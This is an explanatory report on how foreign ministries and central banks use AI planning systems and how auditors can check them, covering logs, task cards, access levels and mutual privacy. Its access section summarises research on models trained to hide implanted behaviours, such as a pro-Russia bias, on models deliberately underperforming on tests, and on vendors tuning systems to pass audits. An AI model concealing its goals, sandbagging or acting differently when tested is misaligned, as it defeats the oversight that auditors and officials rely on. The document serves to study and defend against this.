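# Auditing and interpreting AI planning systems used in diplomacy and economic policy

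## The systems in use and the terms needed to audit them

An AI planning system is a program that proposes or compares courses of action towards a stated goal, whether or not it can carry them out. Foreign ministries have begun to use such programs to prepare for negotiations and draft text, and central banks use them to forecast inflation and other economic quantities. Auditing a planning system means reconstructing what it did from trustworthy evidence, checking that against rules and assigning responsibility. Officials who rely on the system's advice need audits because they cannot tell from a fluent memo whether the figures behind it were current or whether anyone looked at the alternatives.

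The term "AI planning system" covers three different technologies: language models that advise in words, planners that learn by trial and error, and statistical models that forecast. Each leaves different evidence, so an auditor has to know early which one a ministry is using.

### Three kinds of planning system

A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every possible next word or fragment of a word. A program then picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again. The training text includes many treaties, briefings and arguments, so a network that predicts it well can also answer questions, draft and reason in words. The simplest use is as an adviser. For example, a diplomat might paste in a draft fisheries agreement and ask which clauses the other side will resist. The quality of the answer depends partly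 on the training text. Benjamin Jensen directs the Futures Lab at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. In Michigan Public's *Is AI the future of America's foreign policy?*, a 2025 NPR piece, he recalled his team asking one system about deterrence in the Arctic. The answer used "deterrence" in the policing sense and included speculation about arresting Indigenous people for throwing snowballs.

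A language model becomes an agent when a surrounding program runs it in a loop with access to tools. The program gives the model a goal and a list of the tools it may use, such as a search engine, a database or a code interpreter. The model writes a request in a fixed format, for instance to search a treaty database for clauses on dairy imports. Ordinary software runs the search and adds the result to the text the model processes next. The model then writes another request or a final answer. In the usual design, the network does not change between steps, and the agent's memory of the task consists of the growing text and any files it has saved. Much of what shaped the agent's advice is therefore outside the network, in the instructions, search results and tool permissions, and an auditor can read it if someone saved it.

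A language model or agent plans by writing out steps or options and comparing them in words. Its instructions state the goal, but tendencies it acquired in training affect how it pursues that goal. Nobody has to write a formula for what counts as a good outcome, which makes the system easy to start using but makes its plans hard to judge against a standard. The same request can also produce different plans, because the program usually chooses each next word partly at random.

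Reinforcement learning works from a formula. It is training by trial and error, in which behaviour that earns a higher numerical reward becomes more likely. The designers supply a game or simulation to practise in, a set of permitted actions and an objective function, the formula that says what the system is trying to make as large or as small as possible. A common choice is the expected value of

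r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where each r is the reward at one step and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. After very many practice runs the system has a rule that picks an action for each situation. (Researchers call this rule a "policy", which has nothing to do with government policy.) The familiar example is AlphaGo, the Go program that Google DeepMind trained partly by having it play against itself. In 2016 its 37th move in a game against the champion Lee Sedol struck commentators as a mistake, and it turned out to be strong.

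Planning, for a system like AlphaGo, means choosing the action now that leads to the highest total reward later, often by searching through possible continuations. An economic version might adjust tax rates in a simulated country, with a reward equal to output minus some multiple of inequality. Someone has to choose that multiple, and the choice affects which tax rates come out as best. The quality of the plan also depends on how realistic the simulated households are. Diplomacy is even harder to put in this form because it lacks Go's fixed rules, open board and clear winner. Digital Watch's *How AI Is Transforming Diplomacy and Conflict Management* (2026) reports three obstacles that the researcher Charlie Posniak listed at the February 2026 launch of MOVE 37, a Harvard project on AI in negotiation: the interaction keeps changing as the parties respond to one another, some parties deliberately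 misrepresent their positions, and it is unclear what counts as success when many parties are involved.

A statistical forecasting model estimates a relation from past data and applies it to new data. A very simple one would be

next quarter's inflation = a + b × this quarter's inflation + c × wage growth + error

with a, b and c set so that the squared errors over past quarters are as small as possible. Machine-learning versions replace the straight-line formula with a more flexible one and take in many more variables. The Bank of England has forecast services inflation with a machine-learning model, and the Bank of Canada forecasts inflation, economic activity and even the demand for banknotes, according to the Indian government's Economic Survey, as summarised by Wadhwa, in *21% of surveyed banks, institutions implementing/developing AI*. The European Central Bank forecasts inflation with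 AI too.

Such a model becomes part of planning when an official runs it twice, say with the interest rate held at 4% and then with a cut to 3.5%, and compares the results. The comparison is valid only if the model captures what the rate *causes*, but the data record only what happened together. Central banks tend to raise rates when they expect inflation, so high rates and high inflation often occur together, and a carelessly built model could imply that higher rates push prices up. *Diplomacy and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), from the German foreign-policy institute SWP, makes the general point that machine-learning methods find patterns but are not suited to uncovering causes, so conventional scientific investigation remains necessary.

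The three technologies overlap. Developers also use reinforcement learning to train language models, and an agent can call a forecasting model as one of its tools. A single recommendation may therefore depend on all three, and an audit has to trace the recommendation through each one.

### What foreign ministries use

At the start of 2022, the SWP researchers found no reliable indication that any government was systematically using AI for negotiations. They were then running a pilot with the German Foreign Office to see whether AI could predict how states behave in the UN General Assembly, and judged the results still too vague. Use has grown considerably since then, though governments have disclosed far more about using AI to prepare for talks than about using it during them.

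The largest documented case is the US State Department's AI chat assistant, which is meant to take over part of the reading and drafting of diplomatic cables. The department's staff wrote an average of 6,300 cables a day in 2023. The Technology Modernization Fund (TMF), a federal fund that pays for agencies' computing projects, put $18.2 million into the work. According to TMF's *How the State Department Is Putting Generative AI to Work*, the tool has reached 62,000 employees, and users report that it saves them an average of two hours a week. TMF also reports savings of 20,000 hours a week "across top use cases" and projects savings of nearly two million hours for 2026, which it values at $94 million.

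These figures are hard to reconcile. Two hours a week for 62,000 people would be 124,000 hours, about six times the weekly total of 20,000 that TMF gives. That total comes to roughly one million hours a year, half the projection. There may be innocent explanations: the weekly total may cover only the main uses, the average may describe only those who answered a survey, and the projection may assume growth. But the users estimated their own savings, and the fund that published the numbers also paid for the tool. It is safe to conclude that a great many American diplomats have the assistant, but how much time it saves is much less certain. Hours saved also do not measure whether the cables got better or worse.

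Some diplomats use AI to plan as well as draft. *Leading from the Edge* (Kruchoski, 2026) describes an officer who used three AI systems to analyse reactions to a major policy speech, pull together cable traffic and draft strategic recommendations, doing several days' work in an afternoon. Such work is hard to audit because the reasoning may be spread across three systems with no common record. Kruchoski, a former State Department official, also reports on a six-hour event at which ten teams of diplomats built ten tools, including chatbots for practising negotiation. None of the tools needed a software developer, so a ministry's list of purchased systems may omit some that shape its advice.

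In May 2026 Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, revealed that he had built himself a diplomatic "second brain" with an open-source technology called NanoClaw. The Bloomberg columnist Karishma Vaswani writes in The Korea Herald that the tool gathers transcripts, speeches and other material, particularly the minister's own contributions, into a searchable database. Such a database does much less than a system that recommends concessions, but what it retrieves will influence what the minister remembers of a dossier. Vaswani also reports that the United Nations used a platform called Remesh to collect and analyse the views of thousands of Libyans during the peace process in late 2020, and that the World Bank uses AI to predict refugee flows into Uganda from South Sudan and the Democratic Republic of Congo.

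The remarks of Kirill Dmitriev, Russia's special presidential envoy for investment and economic cooperation, are harder to classify. Dmitriev is one of the Kremlin's main channels to the American negotiators on Ukraine. *AI assists in preparing for talks*, a report by the state news agency TASS, quotes him as saying at the AI Journey conference on 27 November 2026 that AI "certainly helps prepare for negotiations". He said that one can enter a prompt about what a diplomatic agreement might look like, then ask how the text could better reflect Russia's stance and supply stronger arguments for its concerns. *ИИ помогает готовиться к международным переговорам, заявил Дмитриев* (2026), a report by the news agency Prime, includes a caution that TASS left out, that one cannot rely on neural networks alone, the output always needs checking, and the human role is extremely important.

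The Ukrainian agency UNIAN (2026), citing the Telegram channel Astra, reported that he said he does this himself. But the words UNIAN quotes are as impersonal as those in the Russian reports, saying that "one can" ask such a question. The Romanian outlet Gândul noted that he did not specify whether he had used AI in the peace talks with the United States. The quoted words support a narrower reading, that a senior negotiator publicly recommended the method. They do not establish that AI drafted any text now under negotiation.

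His example is still useful to an auditor. The second prompt asks for a text that serves one side better, which is an ordinary request for a negotiator. Someone who read the draft without seeing that prompt could mistake it for a neutral compromise.

Other systems are still experiments. The Futures Lab at CSIS, which has funding from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, built an interactive program called Strategic Headwinds to help shape negotiations to end the war in Ukraine. By Jensen's account the researchers trained a model on hundreds of peace treaties and on news articles that set out each side's position, and the model then looks for areas of agreement that might lead to a ceasefire. News articles contain the positions that governments state in public, which are often not the ones they would settle for, so an overlap that the program finds is a suggestion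 to explore. Jensen himself described the use of AI in foreign-policy decisions as still in its infancy, and nothing in his account indicates that negotiators have relied on the tool. (The lab has separately tested how readily various models recommend force.)

MOVE 37, a project of the Belfer Center, Harvard's research centre for international affairs, is at an earlier stage. Its team plans tools for four phases of a negotiation (research, analysis, strategising and execution). The tools include research agents, source checks, and live transcription and translation. The team intends human authority to stay central throughout. Gabriela Ramos, formerly of UNESCO, said at the launch that the negotiations on UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics involved 193 countries and 55,000 comments, and that AI could have helped to map each country's position.

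Other systems are still proposals. *AI-Powered Diplomacy* (Slunkin, 2025) urges the State Department to build a secure, department-wide system that would combine data analysis, negotiation modelling and predictive dashboards. Andrew Moore of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told NPR that AIs might one day begin a negotiation with each other and leave the final pieces to humans. He also imagines diplomats testing their responses to a crisis on simulated foreign leaders.

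None of these accounts describes a system that planned a whole treaty, from the choice of aims to the final text. Governments keep negotiations secret, so this is only weak evidence that no such system has been used. For now, an auditor is more likely to examine an assistant that drafted a paragraph or summarised a file than a system that designed an agreement.

### What central banks use

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution in Basel that serves the world's central banks, tracks their use of AI through its Irving Fisher Committee on statistics. The committee's newest report, *AI readiness in central banks* (Cova, 2026), came out on 28 October 2026. The previous survey, from autumn 2024, covered 60 jurisdictions, according to *IFC survey on central banks’ use of AI and ML*, a set of slides by the committee's chair, Naudon (2025). A chart in BIS's *The use of artificial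 intelligence for policy purposes* shows that 33% of the central banks that responded were discussing AI for internal use extensively, 62% moderately and 5% not at all. These numbers are two years old, and they measure how much central banks discussed AI, which may differ from how much they used it.

Two other surveys measure actual use more closely, and both suggest it is more modest. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance surveyed 130 central banks and financial authorities for an April 2026 study. Only two in ten regulators reported "advanced AI adoption", less than half the rate among the firms they supervise (Global News, *Regulators lag banks in AI as Anthropic’s Mythos raises oversight concerns*, 2026). In the other survey, covered by NDTV, more than 60% of the responding central banks said AI tools did not yet support their core operations, and most early applications were routine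 analysis, such as summarising data or scanning markets.

In the Cambridge study, 69% of all respondents, who also included financial firms and AI vendors, relied on one company, OpenAI. This matters for audits because an institution does not hold all the evidence about its own system when another company controls how the model runs.

The Bank of Russia uses AI for routine operations and the first stage of data analysis, Governor Elvira Nabiullina said at a press conference on 24 April 2026, after a board meeting. TASS's *Bank of Russia uses AI technologies for analysis* quotes her as adding, "Nevertheless, we do not use it when discussing the monetary policy, in decisions." Nakanune.ru's *ЦБ не доверяет нейросетям составление макропрогноза* reports the reasons she gave on another occasion. She said that AI forecasts draw on historical data, that an economy can get into situations it has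 never been in before, and that any model can end up bound by the past. The bank does apply models in its analysis, she said, but people then discuss them.

Her statement is clear about who decides, but not about how much AI shapes what the decision-makers read. If a program sorts or summarises the data at the first stage, the board can miss information the program left out, even if no one uses AI in the discussion. A bank that keeps language models out of its discussions may still use forecasts from statistical models, which count as planning systems once officials use them to compare policies. An auditor would want to trace a rate decision back to the data and note every program used along the way.

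Russia's state system for monitoring national projects, which are government spending programmes, similarly uses AI to identify those likely to miss their targets. Deputy prime minister Dmitry Grigorenko has said that it does this and takes no final decisions, as reported in Vedomosti's *Набиуллина рассказала про использование ИИ в работе Банка России* (2026). Here too, the publicly documented systems forecast, flag and summarise, and none of them plans an economy.

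### Audit and the terms around it

People who ask for control over such systems often use the terms audit, auditability, interpretability, transparency and accountability almost interchangeably. An invented case helps to distinguish them. A trade ministry has an AI agent prepare for talks with a neighbouring country. The agent recommends giving up a five-year limit on dairy imports in return for faster customs checks. The chief negotiator agrees, the treaty takes effect, dairy imports double, and parliament wants to know what happened.

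The ministry's inspector carries out the *audit*. She collects the instructions the agent received, the documents it retrieved, its tool calls and the approvals. She finds that the agent took its import forecast from a spreadsheet that the statistics office had replaced three weeks earlier. A ministry rule requires current figures, and the official who approved the memo never opened the forecast. She can now say what the system did, which rule the ministry broke and who was responsible for noticing the error.

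She could do this because the system had *auditability*, meaning that it produced and kept enough trustworthy evidence for an audit. If the ministry had saved only the finished memo, she would know what the agent recommended but could not find out which spreadsheet it used. Asking the agent afterwards would not help much, because it would generate a plausible account. A log that the negotiating team could edit after the treaty went wrong would also be weak evidence, even if it looked complete.

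The log establishes that the old forecast was among the text the model processed, but not that it caused the recommendation. The instructions also mentioned that the minister wanted a quick deal, and the model might have given up the import limit whatever the figures were. Questions like this belong to *interpretability*, the study of how a model's internal activity produces its outputs. Researchers examine the network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input, and try to work out which parts of the input mattered and how. Jensen told NPR that it was "really difficult to know" why the models his lab tested calculated as they did. The inspector can finish much of her audit without interpretability, because the ministry broke its rule either way, but the remedy depends on what caused the recommendation. If it was the stale forecast, the ministry has to fix a spreadsheet,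 but if the minister's wish for a quick deal was the cause, correcting the spreadsheet won't change the recommendation.

*Transparency* concerns what outsiders can see. The ministry might tell parliament that it used an AI agent, name the supplier, describe the tasks and publish test results. During the talks it had good reason to keep most of this from the neighbouring country. A negotiating system can properly have little transparency but a great deal of auditability if an inspector with security clearance can read everything while the public sees almost nothing. A system can also be transparent but hard to audit. For example, a company may publish all of its model's parameters for anyone to download, while the ministry that runs the model keeps no log.

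*Accountability* means that an identifiable person or office has to explain the decision and bear the consequences. Parliament will summon the chief negotiator to do this. The audit gives her facts, but it cannot make anyone answerable if the ministry never decided who was responsible for approving the agent's memos. Officials also cannot answer well for rules they do not know. At the MOVE 37 launch, Robyn Scott, who heads Apolitical, a company that trains public servants, described a survey of 5,000 public servants. More than 90% saw great potential for AI in the public sector, while 26% said they understood their own country's ethical frameworks.

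## Deciding what to audit and what access it needs

The inspector in the dairy case could answer her question because the ministry had a rule about current figures and someone had broken it. Parliament would probably also ask whether giving up the import limit was good advice. In foreign policy, auditors often cannot answer that kind of question, even years later. Whoever commissions the audit therefore has to settle on narrower questions first. These determine which records the auditor needs and how much of the system she has to see.

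### Why results rarely settle the matter

Suppose a trade ministry's AI agent prepares an opening offer of tariff cuts, and the other country accepts within a week. The offer may have been well judged or far more generous than necessary. A refusal would be just as hard to interpret, because negotiators turn down acceptable offers in the hope of better ones. To tell these cases apart, the ministry would need to know the worst deal the other side would have taken, which the other side works hard to hide.

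Pozniak and Sania (2026), in *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, treat this as a general feature of statecraft, by which they mean forming a state's aims abroad and pursuing them through negotiation, sanctions or force. Governments deliberately misrepresent what they want and what they are doing, and nobody observes what would have happened after a different offer.

The range of possible actions is also open-ended. The board game Diplomacy, a common test for planning systems, has a fixed set of legal moves, but trade negotiators can add a fisheries clause, link tariffs to a visa dispute, or agree to dissolve the body that enforces the rules between them. An auditor therefore cannot list every possible offer and rank the agent's choice against the others.

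Governments also want several things at once, among them security, legitimacy, economic advantage and staying in office. Imagine that offer A is worth 50 million to exporters and costs farmers 20 million, while offer B is worth 30 million to exporters and costs farmers 5 million. Let the value of an offer be

V = exporters' gain − w × farmers' loss

When w = 1, offer A scores 30 and offer B scores 25, but when w = 2, A scores 10 and B scores 20. Two officials can agree on every figure and still disagree about which offer is better, and evidence about the agent can't settle what w should be. Pozniak and Sania conclude that defining success is partly a political act.

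The effects of a tariff agreement appear over months or years, while harvests, exchange rates and governments also change, so an auditor can rarely trace a rise in imports to one paragraph of advice.

For these reasons, Pozniak and Sania argue for checking the process. An auditor should examine the intermediate steps, before and during use, and split a complex task into parts that can each be checked with a true-or-false question. For example, the auditor can check whether the agent used the tariff schedule in force and whether a cited document supports the sentence that cites it. The ministry can also run these checks before it sends the offer, while it can still change it.

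An agent can cite every source correctly, respect every instruction and still propose a foolish offer, so a process audit is better at finding reasons to distrust advice than at establishing that the advice was sound. Auditors can also check some outcomes. If the agent forecast next year's dairy imports, they can eventually compare the forecast with customs data. Central banks can check their inflation forecasts more easily because inflation figures come out regularly. Comparing policies is harder, even for a central bank, because it sets only one interest rate at a time and never sees what a different rate would have done.

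### How much public testing exists

To find out how much evaluation of this kind researchers have published, Pozniak and Sania searched a merged collection of 79,954 records on machine learning, AI governance and fields close to statecraft. The records dated from January 2018 to 22 April 2026, and nearly all had a title and an abstract. A keyword search found 870 candidates, and the authors added 500 records that the search had excluded, to see what it had missed. They then used the language model GPT-5.5 to label all 1,370 by title and abstract. It labelled 413 as relevant, but 310 of those concerned cyber or information operations and another 85 concerned negotiation in general. Only 14 were labelled as statecraft proper, and the authors kept 12 of these after checking them by hand.

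Five of the 12 papers deal with real statecraft, including military decision support, territorial disputes and the risk of escalation, though one of the five does so through simulated wargames that compare human experts with language models. The other seven use games as proxies. Six use the board game Diplomacy, and one uses a Civilization-style computer game. Their titles suggest that none of the 12 tests a system on trade talks.

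Twelve papers make up 0.015% of the collection. That percentage means little, because much of the collection is general machine-learning research, so almost any specialised subject would be a tiny share. The small count is more informative, provided the search missed few papers. A check of 500 rejected records found no overlooked statecraft papers, but by a standard rule of thumb, zero cases in n trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3/n, here 0.6%. Across more than 70,000 rejected records, that would allow over 400 missed papers. It is more reassuring that the search found all 17 papers chosen beforehand as known examples.

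The screen also relied on titles and abstracts, so it could miss a paper that mentions a diplomatic test only in its body. It covered only public work, and Pozniak and Sania acknowledge that governments or vendors may run classified evaluations, in which case the gap in practice is smaller than it appears in the literature. A ministry without access to such evaluations still has to write its own tests, and it will find little public material to copy. The best material would be records of real negotiations, which states are least willing to release.

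### Dividing the work into parts an auditor can check

Pozniak and Sania start from the work a ministry already does and ask where a system would fit. They divide that work into five stages: research, analyse, strategise, execute and monitor. The first four match the phases the MOVE 37 team plans tools for, and the fifth covers what happens after signing. For each stage, they give a sample task and the qualities to check.

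A system used for research might map the parties to a negotiation, along with their interests and constraints. An auditor can trace each claim to its source and check whether the system marks doubtful claims as doubtful. Omissions are harder to spot because nothing in the output points to a missing party. Auditors can look for them by having specialists make their own map before seeing the system's.

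The sample task for analysis is detecting signs of escalation. The auditor can test calibration by checking, for example, whether escalation followed in about 70% of the cases where the system put the risk at 70%. This requires many past cases with known outcomes, and serious crises are rare. It is easier to give the system misleading reports, count its false alarms, and check that its summaries of intelligence reports keep the caveats.

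When a system generates options for a strategy, an auditor can check whether they include ones that avoid escalation, whether each option is lawful, and whether the system describes its drawbacks as well as its benefits, even though nobody can mark one option as correct. She can also ask a second team to criticize the options, then check which of the team's objections the system's output already covered.

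Execution is easier to audit. In the sample task, the system reviews draft language. Its quotations must match the original, and it should list every obligation in the draft and refer ambiguous clauses to a person. In monitoring, the system tracks whether the parties comply with an agreement. Given the same evidence, it should reach the same verdict in March and in September. If two sources conflict, it should report the conflict and refer it to an official.

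Pozniak and Sania offer these as illustrations and report no trial of them in a ministry. The individual checks are familiar from other kinds of AI testing, but it is unclear whether officials would have the time and specialists to carry them out.

### A task card for the tariff offer

To make a stage testable, the paper proposes a task card, a short specification of one bounded task that gives its inputs, output, human role and scoring. It recommends scoring that separates what an auditor can check directly, what experts have to judge, and what the evaluation should leave unresolved. The card should also describe the distortions in the scenario and the conditions under which the system ought to be uncertain.

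The card below applies this to the invented trade ministry, whose agent now prepares an opening offer of tariff cuts for talks with the neighbouring country.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Task | Propose an opening offer of tariff cuts for one round of talks. The task ends when the lead negotiator receives the draft. |
| Inputs | The tariff schedule in force; customs data for the last three full years; the negotiating mandate, with its list of protected products and its ceiling on lost revenue; the other government's public statements |
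| Tools | Search within these files, a spreadsheet and the ministry's trade forecasting model. The agent has no email, no open internet and no contact with the other side. |
| Output | Present and proposed tariff for each product; expected change in imports and revenue; a source for every figure; two alternative offers; a list of what the agent could not establish |
| Human role | A tariff analyst checks the figures. The lead negotiator accepts, rewrites or rejects the offer and signs for it. Only the minister can change the mandate. |
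| Reasons to stop and ask | Two sources give different figures; the mandate is ambiguous; no offer fits within it |
| Distortions planted in tests | An outdated customs table next to the current one; a public statement in which the other side exaggerates how much it cares about steel |
| Checked directly | Figures match their sources; sources are current; no protected product appears; the sums are right; the total stays under the ceiling |
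| Judged by experts | Whether the import forecasts are plausible, whether the alternatives differ in substance, and whether the draft states the trade-offs fairly. Two trade officials mark separately. |
| Left unscored | Whether the other side would have settled for less; whether the agreement would be good for the country |
| Comparison | Offers for the same test scenarios from the team alone, from the agent alone, and from the team with the agent |
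| Records to keep | Instructions, files retrieved, tool calls, model version, the draft and every later edit |

The line between direct checks and expert judgement is less clean than the card suggests. For one product, the revenue lost is

t₀M₀ − t₁M₁

where t₀ and t₁ are the old and new tariff rates and M₀ and M₁ are the value of imports before and after the cut. Say imports are worth 100 million and the offer lowers the tariff from 10% to 4%. If imports stay the same, the ministry loses 6 million. If they rise to 130 million, it collects 5.2 million instead of 10 million and loses 4.8 million. The auditor can verify the old rate, the new rate and the present imports in an afternoon. But if the mandate allows a loss of 5 million on this product, the offer complies only if the forecast of 130 million holds, and that forecast is a matter for the experts. An auditor who reports that the total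 "stays under the ceiling" should name the forecast on which her finding depends.

The comparison row follows a recommendation by Pozniak and Sania. Testing the agent alone would not show whether it improves the ministry's work. Its drafts might be weaker than the team's, or they might be good on average but lead analysts to stop checking, so that the analysts and the agent together miss errors that either would catch alone.

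### Does a scorecard flatten political judgement?

Some critics would keep benchmarks out of foreign policy. Pozniak and Sania themselves raise the objection that a benchmark can oversimplify contested political judgement and separate human agency from the questions of value at stake. In the tariff case, the benchmark covers lost revenue because it appears on the card, but leaves out the effect on dairy farmers in a border region if nobody wrote it down. A negotiator who sees that the draft passed may not think to ask about it.

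Pozniak and Sania agree that ranking models by general diplomatic skill would not be useful. They propose testing bounded tasks inside work that people supervise. This answers the objection about the final decision, which the negotiator and the minister still make. It is less convincing about the card itself, because someone chose the ceiling, the list of protected products and the criteria for a fair statement of trade-offs, and each choice favours some interests over others. Pozniak and Sania partly concede this when they ask that evaluations state whose objectives they represent, which harms they consider and what information they exclude. The card above has no row for this information. A minister should supply it, since an auditor has no authority to decide whose losses matter.

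Another drawback of dividing the work into bounded tasks, such as option lists and draft reviews, is that they capture little of how the parties reach an agreement. That process, including the order of concessions and the gradual growth of trust, can matter as much as the terms. The paper criticises existing tests for ignoring it, but the bounded tasks have much the same weakness.

### What each level of access lets an auditor conclude

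The card describes a whole system, of which the language model is one part. The ministry usually owns or handles the agent's instructions, retrieved documents and tool results, so an inspector can often get them without the vendor's permission. Separate filters may also block or alter text before or after the model runs, as the Belfer Center's primer *AI for Diplomats* points out.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) distinguishes the three levels of model access that researchers usually refer to. Black-box access means sending inputs and reading outputs, white-box access means access to everything inside the model, and grey-box access lies between them. The paper adds "outside-the-box" access to documents, code, training data and the developer's own test results. For a ministry's agent, dividing access into four kinds of material is more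 practical, and each kind supports a different sort of finding.

| Access | What the auditor can do | A finding it could support | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions only | Run invented negotiations through the agent and change one detail at a time | "In 300 trials the agent never offered a cut on a protected product." | How it behaves on other inputs; how a past offer came about |
| Logs | Read the instructions, files, tool calls and approvals from a real case | "The agent retrieved the outdated customs table, and nobody opened it." | Whether that table caused the recommendation |
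| Activations | Measure the model's internal activity as it processes the mandate, and alter it | "Weakening one internal signal linked to the minister's deadline made the offer less generous." | Whether the label on the signal is right; whether the finding holds in other cases |
| Model weights (the numbers fixed in training) | Keep an exact copy, retrain it, and search systematically for inputs that make it fail | "A small amount of retraining brought back behaviour that safety training had suppressed." | What was in the training data; how the ministry used the model |

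*Questions only* is the least access an auditor should accept. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends this minimum because it yields concrete evidence about the specific system, the same test still works after the developer changes the model's design, and the auditor can repeat queries as often as she likes. Human negotiators cannot repeat a decision hundreds of times under controlled conditions. The paper also claims that the results are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice. That is true only if the auditor tests the version in use, with the same instructions and tools, and the system does not behave differently when tested.

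Casper and colleagues stress that a finite set of questions can rule out little. By the rule of thumb above, 300 clean trials put the failure rate below about 1%, but only for inputs like the ones in the trials. A counterpart who wants to manipulate the agent would look for inputs that nobody tried. Questions can show that a failure exists by producing it, but understanding the model's internal workings could, in principle, provide evidence that a failure is absent. For example, an auditor might want to know whether a model panders to the user's politics. If no classifier could tell from the activations whether the user was conservative or liberal, that would be stronger evidence against pandering than any number of conversations in which the model didn't pander. Casper and colleagues concede that the methods for reading activations are imperfect.

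A direct comparison is less favourable to internal access. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built 56 variants of a language model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and trained them not to reveal the behaviour when asked. One of the behaviours is a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions, which is what a foreign ministry might fear from a compromised adviser. A language model acting as an automated investigator examined each variant 16 times with each set of tools. A run succeeded if any of the investigator's ten final guesses was right.

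The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0% with the best tool, which did not look inside the model. With that tool, a helper model wrote many varied openings, and the variant under audit continued them as plain text, outside the usual chat format. No tool that read or altered activations did as well overall. One of them, meant to push the model towards honesty, lowered success to 22.3%, partly because the variants then admitted to faults they did not have and the investigator followed false leads. Tools that used activations did help in some cases. On one group of variants trained to be sceptical of AI regulation, the investigator found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 14 with a tool that describes activations in words, though a questions-only tool raised this to 15.

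Two lessons carry over to a ministry, with some caution. Deeper access helps only if the auditor can use the extra material to form the right hypothesis. An audit that finds nothing is also weak evidence that nothing is wrong, because on the hardest variants the average success rate was 22.2%, and no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Caution is needed because Sheshadri and colleagues deliberately implanted the behaviours in a single type of model, which may make them easier to find than tendencies that arise by accident. Their investigator was also a fairly small model, and skilled people might do better. Tests with people have their own problems. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team of auditors tried to identify which of only ten models were deliberately underperforming on tests. Several methods based on the models' internal activity looked promising,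 but the researchers tried them only after learning which models were underperforming, and they do not count this as strong evidence.

A ministry that negotiates for access should list the exact items it wants, because terms such as "grey-box" and "white-box" have no fixed meaning. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classes retraining the model on the auditor's own data as grey-box access, while Casper and colleagues reserve it for white-box access or a close equivalent. A contract that promised "grey-box access" could therefore include retraining or exclude it.

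Charnock and colleagues also distinguish access to the model from the information and time an evaluator needs. They propose three levels: questioning the model with minimal information, partial internal access with substantial information, and full internal access with comprehensive information. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as adequate for most evaluations, yet outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had less than a week. According to the paper, no outside evaluator had yet piloted full internal access to a closed commercial model. The framework concerns tests for dangerous abilities at AI companies, but the point about time applies to the tariff agent too, because an auditor who receives the logs two days before the talks open will have time to review only a small part of them.

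Cost also matters. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes four levels of assurance for audits of whole AI companies and gives very uncertain estimates of their cost. At the lowest level, for perhaps $300,000 to $600,000, auditors largely take the company's statements at face value. At the next, for $1 million or more, they rely mainly on evidence they gather directly, so they can detect cherry-picked results and gaps between policy and practice. Higher levels could cost several million dollars a year, and the highest is infeasible today, according to the paper. An audit of one ministry agent would be much smaller, but the inspector still has to state in her report which findings she verified and which she accepted on the vendor's word.

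### Secrecy on both sides

Vendors keep their models secret from competitors, as ministries do their positions from other governments. Pozniak and Sania observe that this secrecy makes the most consequential uses the least visible. A security clearance can give an inspector access to the ministry's information but not the vendor's, and her tests may create a new way for information to leak.

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, state the problem with sets. Let P_M be what the model's owner wants to keep private and R_E what the evaluator needs from the owner. Let P_E be what the evaluator wants to keep private and R_M what the owner needs from the evaluator. There is a mutual privacy problem when both overlaps contain something:

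P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅ and P_E ∩ R_M ≠ ∅

In the tariff case, the first overlap includes the activations and details of the vendor's safety filters. The second arises because the vendor wants to be sure the auditor is not copying or misusing the model, and the simplest way to check is to watch her queries. If the model runs on the vendor's servers, every test passes through them anyway. A scenario realistic enough to be worth running could reveal to the vendor which tariffs the ministry is prepared to give up. Some vendors promise to retain no data, but Bucknall and colleagues doubt that an evaluator could verify this.

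A vendor that sees the tests could also tune the model to pass them. Volkswagen did something similar with software that recognised the conditions of an official emissions test and changed how the car ran. An AI vendor would not need software to detect a test, because it usually knows when one is taking place and controls the system throughout.

Pozniak and Sania suggest several remedies without working them out in detail. One is a redacted system card, which is a developer's account of a model's properties, tests and known weaknesses, minus whatever would compromise security. A ministry can learn from it which languages or subjects the developer tested, but a reader cannot judge how important the missing parts are, so someone with clearance should compare it with the full version.

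Synthetic scenarios let an auditor test the agent without disclosing the ministry's mandate. The auditor invents two countries, gives them plausible tariff schedules and keeps the structure of the real task: a ceiling, a list of protected products and a counterpart who exaggerates. She must change the products and rescale the amounts, or readers could infer the real mandate from the scenario. The more she changes, the less certain it is that the agent would behave the same way in the real talks.

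Secure audit sandboxes aim to protect both parties by giving the auditor a closed environment in which to test the model without being able to take it away. *Frontier AI Auditing* adds that the company under audit should not be able to observe or influence the tests, and points to the "clean rooms" in which companies examine each other's confidential files before a merger. One technical version uses secure enclaves, which are protected areas of a chip that keep a computation private. Software from the non-profit OpenMined has run in such enclaves in a trial with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but only on small systems not in commercial use. Bucknall and colleagues note that an earlier demonstration could run only standard benchmarks and disclosed the model's architecture to the evaluator. A ministry could not yet rely on secure enclaves to audit a full-size commercial model.

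Older arrangements may serve better for now. Casper and colleagues suggest hosting auditors at the developer's premises, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency sends inspectors to nuclear facilities. They also describe software interfaces that would let an auditor analyze a model but not copy its weights. Alternatively, a neutral intermediary could see both sides' secrets. For a ministry, this might be the national audit office, if the vendor agreed to give up some control. The ministry can also run a downloadable model on its own servers, which keeps its tests private and gives its inspector the weights, though not necessarily the training data.

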